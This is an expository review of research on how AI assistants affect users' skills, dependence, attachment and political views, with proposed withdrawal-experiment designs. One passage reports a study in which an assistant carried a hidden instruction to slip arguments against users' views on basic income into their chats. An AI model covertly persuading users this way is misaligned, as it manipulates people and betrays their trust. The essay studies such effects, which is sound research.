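
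## Measuring effects on skills

How well people work with an assistant, how well they work on a day when it is missing, and how much their own skill has changed through using it are separate quantities, and each requires a different comparison. Suppose the table shows how many small tasks a programmer would finish in a day under four conditions. (The numbers are invented.)

| | With an assistant today | Without one today |
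|---|---|---|
| After two years of use | 10 | 6 |
| After two years without | 9 | 7 |

The assistant lets the habitual user finish four more tasks today (10 − 6). Researchers can estimate this effect by randomly allowing AI on some tasks and not on others, as METR did in its trials of programmers. They can measure how habitual users perform without the assistant (the 6) by taking it away. The change in skill is the difference within the right-hand column. Because of two years of use, this programmer can finish 6 tasks alone instead of 7. To estimate that change, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use an assistant or not, and later test everyone without one.

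A fall in output during an outage can come from losing the AI's help as well as from losing skill. When the programmer's output falls from 10 tasks to 6, three of the four lost tasks are ones the programmer could not have finished alone even without the two years of AI use. An employer who sees only the fall may wrongly conclude that the programmer has forgotten how to code. If the number in the bottom right were 5 instead of 7, the same fall would go with a gain in skill.

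Everyone in a withdrawal experiment has a history of use, so they all start in the top row. If the control group takes the test with AI and the withdrawal group takes it without, the difference of four tasks measures only how much the AI helps during the test. If both groups work without AI on the first day, both finish six tasks. Researchers have to test both groups without AI again some weeks later to see whether the withdrawal group has improved from six tasks toward seven.

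The tests also need supervision, because people's work at home can improve even if they learn nothing. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) uses the term "GenAI substitution hypothesis" for the idea that students get better grades on essays, problem sets and take-home exams because AI replaces some of their effort. In the trial by Contractor and Reyes, essays by students who were allowed to use AI scored 0.34 SD higher than the control group's, but the share of text that a detector attributed to AI was also 22 percentage points higher. To measure learning, the researchers had students write another essay a week later, under supervision and without AI.

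### Fractions and reading after a few minutes of help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,222 Americans recruited through Prolific, in which people did worse alone after a short session with AI. In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems. A randomly chosen group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer by asking for it. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning and gave everyone three more problems to work on alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on correct answers. Each experiment took about 15 minutes.

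| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved alone (AI group / control) | Skipped (AI group / control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, replication | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% (not significant) |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first row probably overstates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group could reach 3 by copying answers. This rule and an attention check removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, so weak solvers stayed mainly in the AI group. In the replication, the researchers screened people with a short test before anyone had AI. They then lost similar shares of both groups, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

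Some of the gap comes from people giving up, because skipped problems counted as wrong. If the AI group had skipped as rarely as the control group and solved the extra problems at its usual rate, the gap would have been about two fifths smaller in each experiment. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels harder. But these participants earned the same whether they tried or not, and they had just lost the assistant without warning, so some may have skipped out of annoyance. Paying for each correct answer would help separate people who could not solve the problems from people who did not want to.

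The experiments do not show that anyone lost a skill they had before. The control group practiced alone and saw the correct solution after each mistake, while many people in the AI group hardly practiced. One of the three fraction problems on the test was also repeated from the practice set. Missed practice could therefore explain much of the result. That would still matter for a student who does all their homework with AI, but it is different from losing an existing skill, such as an accountant forgetting how to do accounts.

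After the replication, participants in the AI group reported how they had used the AI. The 61% who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the test problems. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group's 77%. Because participants chose what to ask for, the type of help may not have caused this difference. The remaining 12% said they had not used the AI, so they had worked alone like the control group, yet they solved 89%. They were probably different from the control group to begin with, although there were only 37 of them and chance may have contributed.

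Random assignment establishes only the average loss of 6 points, not how it was divided among these groups. If everyone who used the AI lost the same amount, about 7 points, then without AI the people who asked for hints would have scored 83% and the people who asked for answers 72%. That is a believable difference between careful and hurried participants, and hints would then have done as much harm as answers. All the groups had similar scores before the experiment, but those scores came from three easy problems, which are a poor measure of how someone handles harder ones.

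### Classroom trials

Contractor and Reyes gave students up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Those allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test right afterward (0.28 SD, p = 0.021). A week later they scored 3.9 points higher (0.21 SD, p = 0.068), and their unaided essays were 0.24 SD better (p = 0.083). Neither of the later results is significant on its own, though both favor the AI group. The AI group broke the rules more often during the first test, and excluding the students who admitted doing so reduces the immediate effect to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so the later results are more trustworthy in that respect.

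Among these students, those who had AI explain things did better a week later than those who had it write for them. But they, too, chose how to use AI, so the comparison is not randomized. It is also fragile. The July 2026 version of the paper classified 32% of AI users as having AI do the work for them, while the October version classified 9% that way, which is probably fewer than ten students.

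Longer trials have also produced conflicting results. Barcaui's *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* randomly assigned 120 undergraduates to study a topic with or without ChatGPT and gave them a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT group answered 57.5% of the questions correctly and the other group 68.5% (p = 0.002). But the reported statistics imply that only about 85 of the 120 took the test, and the missing students could have changed the result considerably. rojasc's *Does AI Change How Students Learn?*, a semester-long classroom experiment, found no difference in exam results between course sections with and without AI. With 57 students, that comparison could reliably detect only effects of about 0.75 SD or more, so it does not rule out a loss as large as the one Barcaui found.

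*Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) randomized advice on using AI. About 300 econometrics students in Chile had access to a chatbot built on their course materials. Before the midterm exam, a random third received emails encouraging them to use it. Reported use rose by 11 percentage points, but grades did not change. Before the final exam, a random half received emails explaining how to use it as a tutor, with prompts for step-by-step reasoning and practice questions. Their exam scores rose by 0.21 SD.

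This is better evidence that the type of use matters than the two comparisons based on students' own choices. It does not show whether students would have done better without AI, because both groups had the chatbot. The emails may have helped simply by getting students to do more practice questions.

A study without random assignment found much larger losses. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) used 30 months of records on 26,811 secondary-school students in a Chinese county. Six months after students started using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes, but their scores on closed-book monthly exams had fallen by 20%. Losses on the high-school and college entrance exams took about two years to reach full size. Losses were small among students who kept spending as much time on homework as nonusers.

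The researchers compared the change in each student's scores after starting to use AI with the change among students who never started. This comparison is valid only if both groups' scores would otherwise have changed by the same amount. A student who is losing interest in school may start copying homework from a chatbot, and would have done worse on exams anyway. The estimated fall in monthly exam scores is 1.4 SD, or about half that when scaled by the more common measure, differences within a single subject. Even the smaller figure is several times larger than most effects in the randomized trials. If the estimated timing is right, though, a trial lasting a few weeks would miss most of the harm.

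### Why the results differ

Contractor and Reyes averaged the results of 14 other experiments on AI and learning and found that AI raised test scores by 0.19 SD (confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). Individual trials range from clear losses to clear gains, so the average poorly predicts the effect in any particular classroom.

The design of the tool explains some of the variation. Bastani and colleagues tested two versions of a GPT-4-based math assistant with Turkish high-school students. One gave unrestricted access, and the other was guarded, offering hints written by teachers instead of solutions. According to *Verified, not generated* (2026), students with unrestricted access did better in practice but worse on the exam once they had lost the assistant, while the guarded version largely avoided this harm. The researchers assigned the versions, so this comparison, unlike the one by Liu and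 colleagues, does not depend on students' choices.

But restricting access to AI does not always help students learn. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave some of 334 university students an AI tutor while they prepared for an exam. Access raised test scores by 0.23 SD compared with a textbook alone. Students who could use the tutor throughout did better than those who first had to read on their own.

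Incentives may explain this. Fischer and colleagues rewarded students for their exam results, and there was no homework for the AI to do for them. Students with weekly assignments get credit for finished work, which an assistant can supply. Participants in the fraction experiments earned a flat fee, so they had a reason to finish quickly by asking for the answer.

The measured effect also depends on what the control group did. Liu and colleagues had their control group practice the same kind of problem that was on the test, so the AI group missed some practice each time the AI solved a problem for them. The control group in Contractor and Reyes's trial read and searched the web about an unfamiliar topic, and the test covered facts and concepts that a chatbot can explain well. That trial's AI group would probably have looked worse compared with students who had a good human tutor.

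### Months of use at work

The longest randomized trial of AI use among these studies involved patent lawyers. The Signal, a newsletter about AI, reports that Autor and colleagues randomized access to AI among 133 lawyers at 11 US firms for three months. On a final test without AI, the lawyers who had used it scored 0.32 SD higher than the control group. The advantage was 0.45 SD among senior lawyers, while junior lawyers had both more good results and more poor ones. This may be because people need a solid grounding before they can learn from an assistant's drafts. According to the trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, the lawyers also had training in how to use AI for patent drafting, so the result may not apply to people who work out their own habits.

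Other findings are less favorable. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment in which developers used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library and then did substantially worse than others on a test without AI. They also cite signs of lost skill, from a non-randomized study, among endoscopists (doctors who examine patients with internal cameras) after AI became routine in their work.

Some customer-support workers at one company had an AI tool that suggested replies during chats with customers, based on how successful workers had handled earlier chats. The tool occasionally crashed for minutes or hours, once because an engineer was testing how much traffic it could take. Some workers had been using it for months when they lost access. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* reports that during these outages, workers who had been using the tool continued to outperform those who had never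 had it. Because neither group had suggestions at the time, this comparison measures skill, like the one in the right-hand column of the programmer's table.

The timing supports the idea that workers had learned something. If the tool failed a month after they started using it, their chats took almost as long as before they had it. If it failed after three months, their chats were noticeably shorter than before they had it. The improvement appeared among workers who had followed many of the suggestions from the start, but not among those who had mostly ignored them.

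This evidence is weaker than a randomized test would provide, however, because outages were rare and did not happen at random. The estimates suggest that the tool shortened chats by 10% to 15% when it was working and by 15% to 25% during outages. Losing the tool is unlikely to have made anyone faster, so either the outages coincided with easier chats or the estimates are too noisy to compare. During outages, the researchers could also measure only how long chats lasted, not whether workers solved the customer's problem. Workers who followed the suggestions may also have already been keener to learn.

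Even if the result is correct, it mostly concerns people who were still learning the job, because the tool helped new and less skilled workers most. The workers also had to read each suggestion and decide whether to use it, and on average they used only 38%. An experienced writer who has let ChatGPT produce every first draft for two years gets much less practice than these workers did.

### Testing whether skills come back

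Worries about deskilling are mostly about people who could once do the work and may have lost the ability through years of not doing it. Most trials give people AI and take it away within hours or days, which is far too short to show such a loss. Researchers cannot realistically assign people to years of use, but they can recruit people who have already used AI for years, take the assistant away, and test whether the skill recovers.

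Such a trial could recruit people who wrote reports for a living before they had an assistant and now use one for most of their drafts. Half would give up AI for eight weeks. Both groups would write short reports under supervision and without AI at the start, after two, four and eight weeks, and a month after the withdrawal group got its assistants back. Graders would not know who was in which group. Participants would know in advance that they could not use AI in these tests and would earn more for better reports, which should reduce the surprise and indifference that may have affected the fraction experiments.

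People usually do better on a test the second time, even if their skill has not changed. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting the control group's improvement:

*recovery = (last score − first score in withdrawal group) − (last score − first score in control group)*

If the withdrawal group rose from 60 points to 68 and the control group from 60 to 65, the estimated recovery would be 3 points. The researchers would need several equally difficult versions of the test, given in random order, so that nobody could improve by remembering the questions.

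Subtracting the control group's improvement could make the recovery look too small, because the tests may be the only unaided writing that the control group does, and four sessions may be enough to bring back some of its skill. The researchers could have a random half of each group take only the first test and the one after eight weeks. Comparing this half with the people who took every test would show how much the extra tests helped, and whether they helped the control group more.

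By the eighth week, people in the withdrawal group would also be used to working without AI, while people in the control group might have used ChatGPT on the morning of a test. Some of the difference in scores would then come from the control group being unaccustomed to working without AI, which could disappear after a day or two. Having the control group stop using assistants for two days before each test would reduce this problem with little downside.

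An experiment with about 200 people per group would detect a recovery of 0.2 SD four times out of five, if first and last scores correlated at 0.7. Detecting an effect of 0.1 SD, as in the loneliness result, would take about 800 per group.

Scores could rise because eight weeks of practice taught people new skills, rather than because they recovered old ones. Reports that participants wrote before they had AI would help distinguish the two, if graders could score them on the same scale. If scores did not rise, people may have lost nothing, or the loss may fade too slowly to detect in eight weeks, as in the fading model for loneliness. They may also have avoided writing during the break. The researchers should record how many reports each person wrote alone, because giving up ChatGPT does not restore the skills of people who hand the work to a colleague.

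After the last unaided test, both groups could write one more report with AI. People who had spent eight weeks without it might have become better at spotting its mistakes, or they might have fallen behind in using it. An employer deciding whether to require regular practice without AI would need to know how well staff write both alone and with the assistant they will have on most days.

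## Measuring dependence

People often say that someone depends on an assistant if they work badly without it, open it out of habit, use it more than they would like, or would miss it as they would miss a friend. A withdrawal experiment would reveal each of these differently.

| Kind of dependence | Example | What a withdrawal experiment would observe |
|---|---|---|
| Needing the assistant for a task | A student cannot write working code without ChatGPT | Slower, worse or unfinished work during the break, with a recovery once access returns |
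| Habit | Someone opens ChatGPT whenever a question comes up | Urges that weaken during the break, and lower use after it |
| Use beyond what one wants for oneself | Someone plans to write their own emails but keeps asking ChatGPT | Lapses that the person did not intend, and a wish to keep the block |
| Emotional attachment | Someone tells a chatbot about their day every evening | Sadness or a sense of loss, even if no task suffers |

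A translator may need ChatGPT for every contract but never think about it at the weekend. Someone else may chat with it every night without needing it for any task. An app blocker might help a person who uses ChatGPT more than they want to, but it would only stop the translator from working.

### What users mean by dependence

In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) asked 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly what dependence on AI means to them. Respondents answered an online questionnaire in their own words and described three aspects of dependence: turning to AI constantly and for everything, using it to save time and effort, and handing over their own learning, decisions or emotional problems. One respondent had relied on AI to pass a math class, and another felt unable to make a decision without consulting a chatbot. Many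 also felt their abilities were fading.

About a quarter of the participants, 74 people, considered themselves dependent. They typically used chatbots several times a day, while the others used them several times a week, but session length did not differ significantly between the two groups. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship.

Yet these 74 people mostly disagreed with the statements in existing questionnaires about AI dependence. Like everyone else, they typically chose the strongest disagreement when asked whether losing access would be unbearable. Many of these questionnaires borrow from research on addiction and emotional dependence, whereas the participants mostly understood dependence as need and habit. A withdrawal experiment that measured only distress might therefore find little dependence even if a quarter of its participants considered themselves dependent.

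Software engineers in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) similarly associated dependence mainly with doing routine work faster. Some people also use chatbots compulsively. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people absorbed in role-play, people attached to a chatbot companion, and people who cannot stop asking questions.

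A newer questionnaire, the LLM-D12, has separate items for practical and emotional dependence. Oh and colleagues used the practical items, which give a score from 6 to 36, to choose participants for their South Korean diary study. The participant with the lowest score, 16, used language models more than 20 times a day, while an English teacher who used them 6 to 10 times a day scored 26. Ten participants are too few to establish a pattern, but these two show that one person can use language models much more often than another and still feel less dependent on them. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026) recommends adding usage logs and measures of reliance on particular tasks, and notes that there is little evidence so far linking high scores to harm.

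The diary study also shows that whether people need an assistant depends on the standard of work they expect. One graduate student always had ChatGPT correct her English emails to her professor. During the break, she decided that they did not have to be perfect and sent them anyway. Researchers would conclude that she did not need the assistant if they recorded only whether she sent her emails, but they might conclude that she did if they graded her English.

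### Testing for habit and self-control problems

Researchers can test whether app use is habit-forming by temporarily paying people to use an app less. If people cut back while they are paid and still use the app less after the payments stop, their earlier use was probably part of the reason they kept using it.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, ran this test in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults with Android phones. For three weeks, a randomly chosen quarter could earn $2.50 for every hour they cut from their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. They still used these apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that.

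To detect self-control problems, the researchers let a random 60% of participants set daily time limits for each app. A new limit took effect only the next day, so people had to decide in advance. Someone who always uses an app as much as they planned has no reason to restrict themselves. But 78% of this group set limits low enough to affect them and kept them until the last weeks. The group's use fell by an average of 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, participants gave up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks.

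The researchers combined both results in a model of how past use affects present use. In simplified form:

*use this period = usual demand + λ × habit stock + effect of temptation*

*next period's habit stock = ρ × (this period's habit stock + this period's use)*

The habit stock measures past use, giving recent use the most weight. The parameter ρ sets how much of the stock carries over from one three-week period to the next, and λ sets how strongly the stock raises use. Temptation is whatever makes people use the apps more than they would have chosen in advance.

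The estimates are ρ = 0.30 and λ = 1.15. Cutting use by one minute a day in one period therefore cuts use in the next period by 1.15 × 0.30, or about 0.34 minutes a day. For people who cut down by 56 minutes, the predicted cut in the next period is 0.34 × 56 = 19 minutes. One period later, the 19-minute cut contributes 0.34 × 19, and what remains of the original cut contributes 0.34 × 0.30 × 56, for a total of about 12 minutes. The match with the data does not test the model, because the researchers estimated ρ and λ from these same results.

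The model can also estimate the long-term effect of temptation. Limits initially reduced use by 24 minutes a day, which the researchers take as the direct effect of removing temptation. Lower use then shrinks the habit stock, which lowers use again, and so on. Once use settles, the total effect is:

*24 / (1 − λρ / (1 − ρ)) = 24 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day*

That is 31% of the participants' normal use, hence the paper's headline result that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. This figure is less certain than the experimental results. The model predicts that the effect of the limits grows over time, but the effect shrank slightly in the experiment, perhaps because people lost the motivation to keep to the limits.

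Use may be lower after a payment ends for reasons other than a weakened compulsion. Allcott and colleagues point out that people may have learned something during the experiment or let their online friendships lapse. With AI assistants, someone might discover during a break that a colleague gives better advice than ChatGPT, and keep asking the colleague.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the companion bot Replika or play word games for at least 10 minutes a day for three weeks. Guingrich and Graziano predicted that the chatbot would be no more habit-forming than the games. Four weeks after the study ended, they checked how much each group had kept up its activity. Without the word-game group, continued chatting might show only that people tend to keep up anything they have done every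 day for three weeks.

### AI use after the two-week break

The Stanford-led trial had the components of a habit test, because it paid people to stop using AI and measured their use afterward. Two weeks after the break, people in the two-week group reported spending 0.43 SD less time on AI than the control group (p < 0.001) and using it less intensively (−0.28 SD, p = 0.001). They also reported 0.12 SD less problematic use, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.079).

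ChatGPT's records did not confirm the drop. The two-week group sent slightly fewer messages, started fewer chats and spent about 68 fewer minutes on ChatGPT over two weeks than before the trial, but none of these changes differed significantly from the control group's (p = 0.855 for messages, 0.686 for chats and 0.800 for time).

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the break lastingly changed participants' perceptions of their AI use, which may explain why the surveys and the usage records disagree. People who have just managed two weeks without AI may come to think of themselves as light users, or may want to report that the experience did them good. But both measures could also be accurate, because the surveys asked about AI in general and the records covered only ChatGPT. Participants may have gone back to ChatGPT but not to Claude or Gemini. Also, only 326 of the 442 people who answered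 the follow-up survey shared their records.

The records are also too imprecise to rule out a real drop. The researchers analyzed usage on a logarithmic scale. If the published estimates are on that scale, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 34% fewer to 42% more for messages, and from 63% less to more than twice as much for time. In the phone experiment, about a third of the reduction persisted into the next three weeks. A similar habit effect after complete abstinence would cut ChatGPT use by about a third, which is at the edge of the interval for messages and well inside the interval for time. The result for chats looks more precise, but at least one of its p-values must be wrong, because the adjusted one (0.451) is lower than the unadjusted one and the adjustment cannot lower a p-value.

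The trial therefore can't show whether two weeks away weakened a habit. This also makes the loneliness result harder to interpret. If people really were using less AI at the follow-up, that could explain why they were still less lonely. If they had returned to their old level of use, something else must have lasted, such as renewed contact with friends.

The researchers could use their existing data on the 326 people with both measures to check whether the two-week group underestimated its ChatGPT use more than the control group did. If so, that would suggest a change in perception or reporting, although an exact comparison would require answers about ChatGPT alone. In a future trial, researchers could ask for records from several assistants before randomization and collect them for several months.

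### A block that people can bypass

The University of Calgary study gives participants a block that they can bypass, followed by a full one. The first block is meant to show how much effort people will make to reach an assistant, which neither a payment nor a full block can show. Participants also take laboratory tests and answer short questions three times a day. The researchers want to measure productivity, stress, fatigue and daily habits. Recruitment has closed, but the study has not yet reported results.

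The bypassable phase separates use that people give up at the first obstacle from use they will make an effort to keep. Suppose someone normally sends 20 messages a day, 8 when they have to bypass a block, and none under the full block. The 12 messages that disappeared first were probably habitual or merely convenient. The other 8 were worth the extra effort, and the full block shows what happens when the person has to do without them. Restoring normal access afterward shows whether the person goes back to sending 20.

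How many messages people still send during the withdrawal phase depends on how much effort it takes to bypass the block. *SwitchTube* (2026), a paper on tools that help people limit their own screen time, notes that stricter or more inconvenient tools generally reduce use more. If bypassing the block takes one click, people may soon do it automatically, and the withdrawal phase will hardly differ from normal use.

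Bypasses also don't show whether someone needed the assistant or lacked self-control, because people may get around the block to meet a deadline or because they gave in to temptation. Researchers could ask participants each morning how many times they intend to bypass the block, and ask for the reason each time they do. If someone who planned three bypasses makes eight, and no unexpected work came up, the extra five suggest a self-control problem. Researchers could also let participants choose before the full block whether to keep the bypass. Someone who asks to have it removed, like people who set limits on their phones, probably expects to use the assistant more than they want to.

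### The price of giving up an assistant

Economists often measure how much people value something they already have by asking what payment they would accept to give it up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues offered each respondent one of seven amounts, from $1 to $500, to go without AI tools for a month, and used the share who accepted each amount to estimate how much people valued the tools. The average in March 2026 was $124.50, far above the median of about $11, because a minority wanted much larger payments. Frequency of use was the best predictor of how much someone valued AI. The median was about $37 higher for regular users than for infrequent ones, and about $9 higher for people who used AI at work. In a July 2026 update, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that individual valuations had fallen slightly since March.

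The price people demand to give up an assistant reflects both its usefulness and their attachment to it, so a high price alone does not show dependence. A freelancer who would lose $500 of work without ChatGPT and a lonely person who could not bear to lose its company might both refuse $400 to stop using it. Self-control problems can also lower the price, because someone who wants to cut down may welcome a reason to stop. In the phone experiment, 24% of participants said they valued being paid to reduce their use partly because it gave them an incentive to do so, even if they might earn less than they would from a fixed sum.

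The offers for giving up AI were also hypothetical. In a withdrawal experiment, researchers could make them real by honoring the choices of a few randomly selected participants, as in the phone experiment, and could ask participants for their price again after the break. In the 2018 Facebook experiment, people valued the platform less after four weeks away. A similar drop for ChatGPT would suggest that people had overestimated how much they would miss it, found other ways to do their work, or lost some of the habit.

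Prices would be easier to interpret if people were asked about one kind of use at a time. In the French trial of daily personal conversations with AI, Fréget and colleagues planned to ask how much people would have to be paid to give up AI for personal purposes for one week, which leaves out most of AI's value for work. If people assigned to the conversations demanded more than the control group, a month of talking to AI would have increased their demand for it, perhaps because they had become attached to the chatbot or found its advice useful. The trial's registration lists no results for this outcome.

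### Attachment after repeated conversations

Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it. The two usually go together, but in addiction people may want something more while enjoying it less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots can have this effect. The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal calculations to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, expressed feelings and tried to build a relationship. They randomly assigned people to a version and to discussing either personal matters or politics.

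At first, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. But people who used the warm versions reported an average of 6 points more sadness when conversations ended. This sadness grew over the month with every version, and faster with the warm ones. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, while their sense that the chatbot understood them declined.

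The warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health compared with the cold ones. The confidence intervals exclude a benefit larger than 0.05 SD for emotional health and 0.10 SD for social health. People could therefore become more attached to a chatbot without being noticeably better off.

The researchers also let participants say goodbye to the chatbot at the end, which took extra time, and 44% did. In a separate group that had talked to it only once, a month earlier, the odds of saying goodbye were half as high, which corresponds to about 28% of people. Participants were not randomly assigned to these two groups, so the difference may not come from the extra conversations. Some people may also have said goodbye out of politeness. On average, the warm versions of the chatbot did not produce significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones.

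Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependence because they grew sadder about endings while liking the chatbot less. That percentage is hard to interpret because about a quarter of people would show this combination by chance if both ratings fluctuated at random. The comparison between randomly assigned versions is more informative. About one more person in every 23 showed the pattern with a warm version than with a cold one. Among people who had both a warm chatbot and personal conversations, about one more in every 11 showed it than among people who had neither.

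Attachment was strongest with moderately warm versions, and the typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to that level. Some users of general-purpose assistants may therefore become attached even if they never look for a companion. In a withdrawal experiment, researchers could ask separately whether people miss the conversations and whether they miss the help, and repeat the questions for several weeks to see how long the sadness lasts. The experiment would probably underestimate attachment because the people who would miss an assistant most are likely to refuse to give it up. It could also harm some of those who agree.

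## Measuring effects on beliefs and political views

An assistant can change what people know and think even if they never grow attached to it. Nobody seems to have published a withdrawal experiment with AI assistants that measured political outcomes, so researchers planning one have to estimate the likely effects from other evidence. That evidence suggests ordinary use has small average effects, which an experiment the size of the Stanford-led trial would probably fail to detect.

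### Five outcomes that can change separately

Someone who learns from ChatGPT that a candidate wants to raise the minimum wage may not change their views on wages, the candidate or the other party's voters. Researchers therefore need separate measures for knowledge and for each of these views.

| Outcome | What participants do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | Pick out real recent events from invented ones, and match candidates to their policies | Share of correct answers |
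| Belief in false claims | Judge a mixture of true statements and false ones in circulation | How well they tell the two apart |
| Issue positions | Rate their agreement with specific policies | Position on each issue, and distance toward their own party's side |
| Hostility between parties | Rate supporters and politicians of both parties | Rating of own party minus rating of the other |
| Vote choice | Report their vote after the election | Candidate chosen, and how well that candidate matches their policy views |

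The test of false claims also needs to include true statements, because otherwise people who had become suspicious of everything would appear better informed. To measure partisan hostility in their 2020 experiments, Allcott and colleagues averaged three differences between people's ratings of their own party and the other party: how much they liked its supporters, how much they liked its candidates, and how smart they thought its members were. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), a trial of political conversations with chatbots, also measures how far apart people think the parties are, which can change while their own opinions stay the same.

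Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 voters in California and Texas in 2024. People who used an AI voter guide chose candidates closer to their policy preferences than people who used their usual sources, and also reported less hostility toward the other party. A comparison of vote shares would miss the effect on candidate choice if equal numbers of voters switched to each party.

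### Knowledge with and without the assistant

*BallotBot* (Ash, Galletta and Opocher) tested a chatbot built on California's official voter guide. Before the November 2024 election, 1,463 Californians answered questions about a ballot measure, half using the chatbot and half using the guide itself. Accuracy on the harder questions was 18% higher with the chatbot, and people who used it were about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer. A week later, everyone took a similar quiz without either source, and the two groups scored the same.

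Losing the assistant may also make little difference to what people know if they search the web instead. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) report trials with 2,858 people in the United Kingdom in which researching political issues with a chatbot raised knowledge about as much as searching the web.

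Researchers should not just ask people how informed they feel. *The News with ChatGPT* reports an experiment in which 921 people in the United States and India got news in one of four formats. Those who used GPT-4o thought they had learned more but were worse at telling true claims from false ones.

A quiz limited to national news would miss false beliefs about the details of a particular election. According to Democracy Works' *Democracy's AI-Fueled Information Challenge*, chatbots gave wrong answers to 34% of questions about an election in Scotland in May 2026, including questions about its date and the identification voters needed.

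### What assistants can do when told to persuade

Assistants can be very persuasive under the right conditions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid people in the UK to discuss a policy by text with an AI model or a human. Participants rated their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. The humans they talked to included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and earned bonuses for success. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points and the AI by about 13.

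Much of the advantage seems to come from volume. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. In a separate experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to charity.

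Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more natural conditions. They built their own assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, a random group used a version with a hidden instruction to argue against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The instruction told the assistant to raise the subject briefly, at most once per conversation, and only where it fit naturally. Everyone else used the ordinary version, and some also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

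| Persuasion | Change in views (SD) | Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The confidence interval for the 1-point change runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the covert argument may have changed no votes. The effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. Even after the team added an economics news story and suggested topics to everyone's home screen, 40% of the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. But this explains only part of the difference between the covert argument and the open conversation. Among people who received the covert argument because of their assignment, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 SD, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A sentence or two during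 a chat about household budgets apparently persuades people much less than a sustained argument does.

The 21 points may also overstate the lasting effect of an open conversation, because participants gave their opinions immediately afterward. The team canceled a follow-up planned for four weeks later. In an earlier test on the same platform, the team had paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that presented it favorably. Their views shifted by 0.17 SD, and 0.10 SD of that shift remained after three weeks.

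Neither study measures the effect of ordinary use. Hackenburg and colleagues chose when people would discuss politics and instructed the AI to change their minds. In the covert experiment, people mostly chose their own topics, but both groups used an assistant. The comparison therefore measures the effect of the hidden instruction and misses any influence the ordinary assistant had on both groups.

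A trial in Benin comes closer to ordinary use, though it gives people access to AI instead of taking it away. Eke and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information*, registered a plan to study about 3,000 university students around the country's April 2026 presidential election. Two thirds would get free access to a chatbot on WhatsApp and could ask it anything, although paid quizzes would encourage them to use it. The outcomes include political knowledge, policy positions and votes. The registration lists no results.

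### Answers that lean toward the user's own party

An assistant can also influence people without being instructed to persuade them. Even an accurate answer can emphasize some facts over others. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which accurate AI summaries, written in response to neutral questions about history, shifted readers' opinions.

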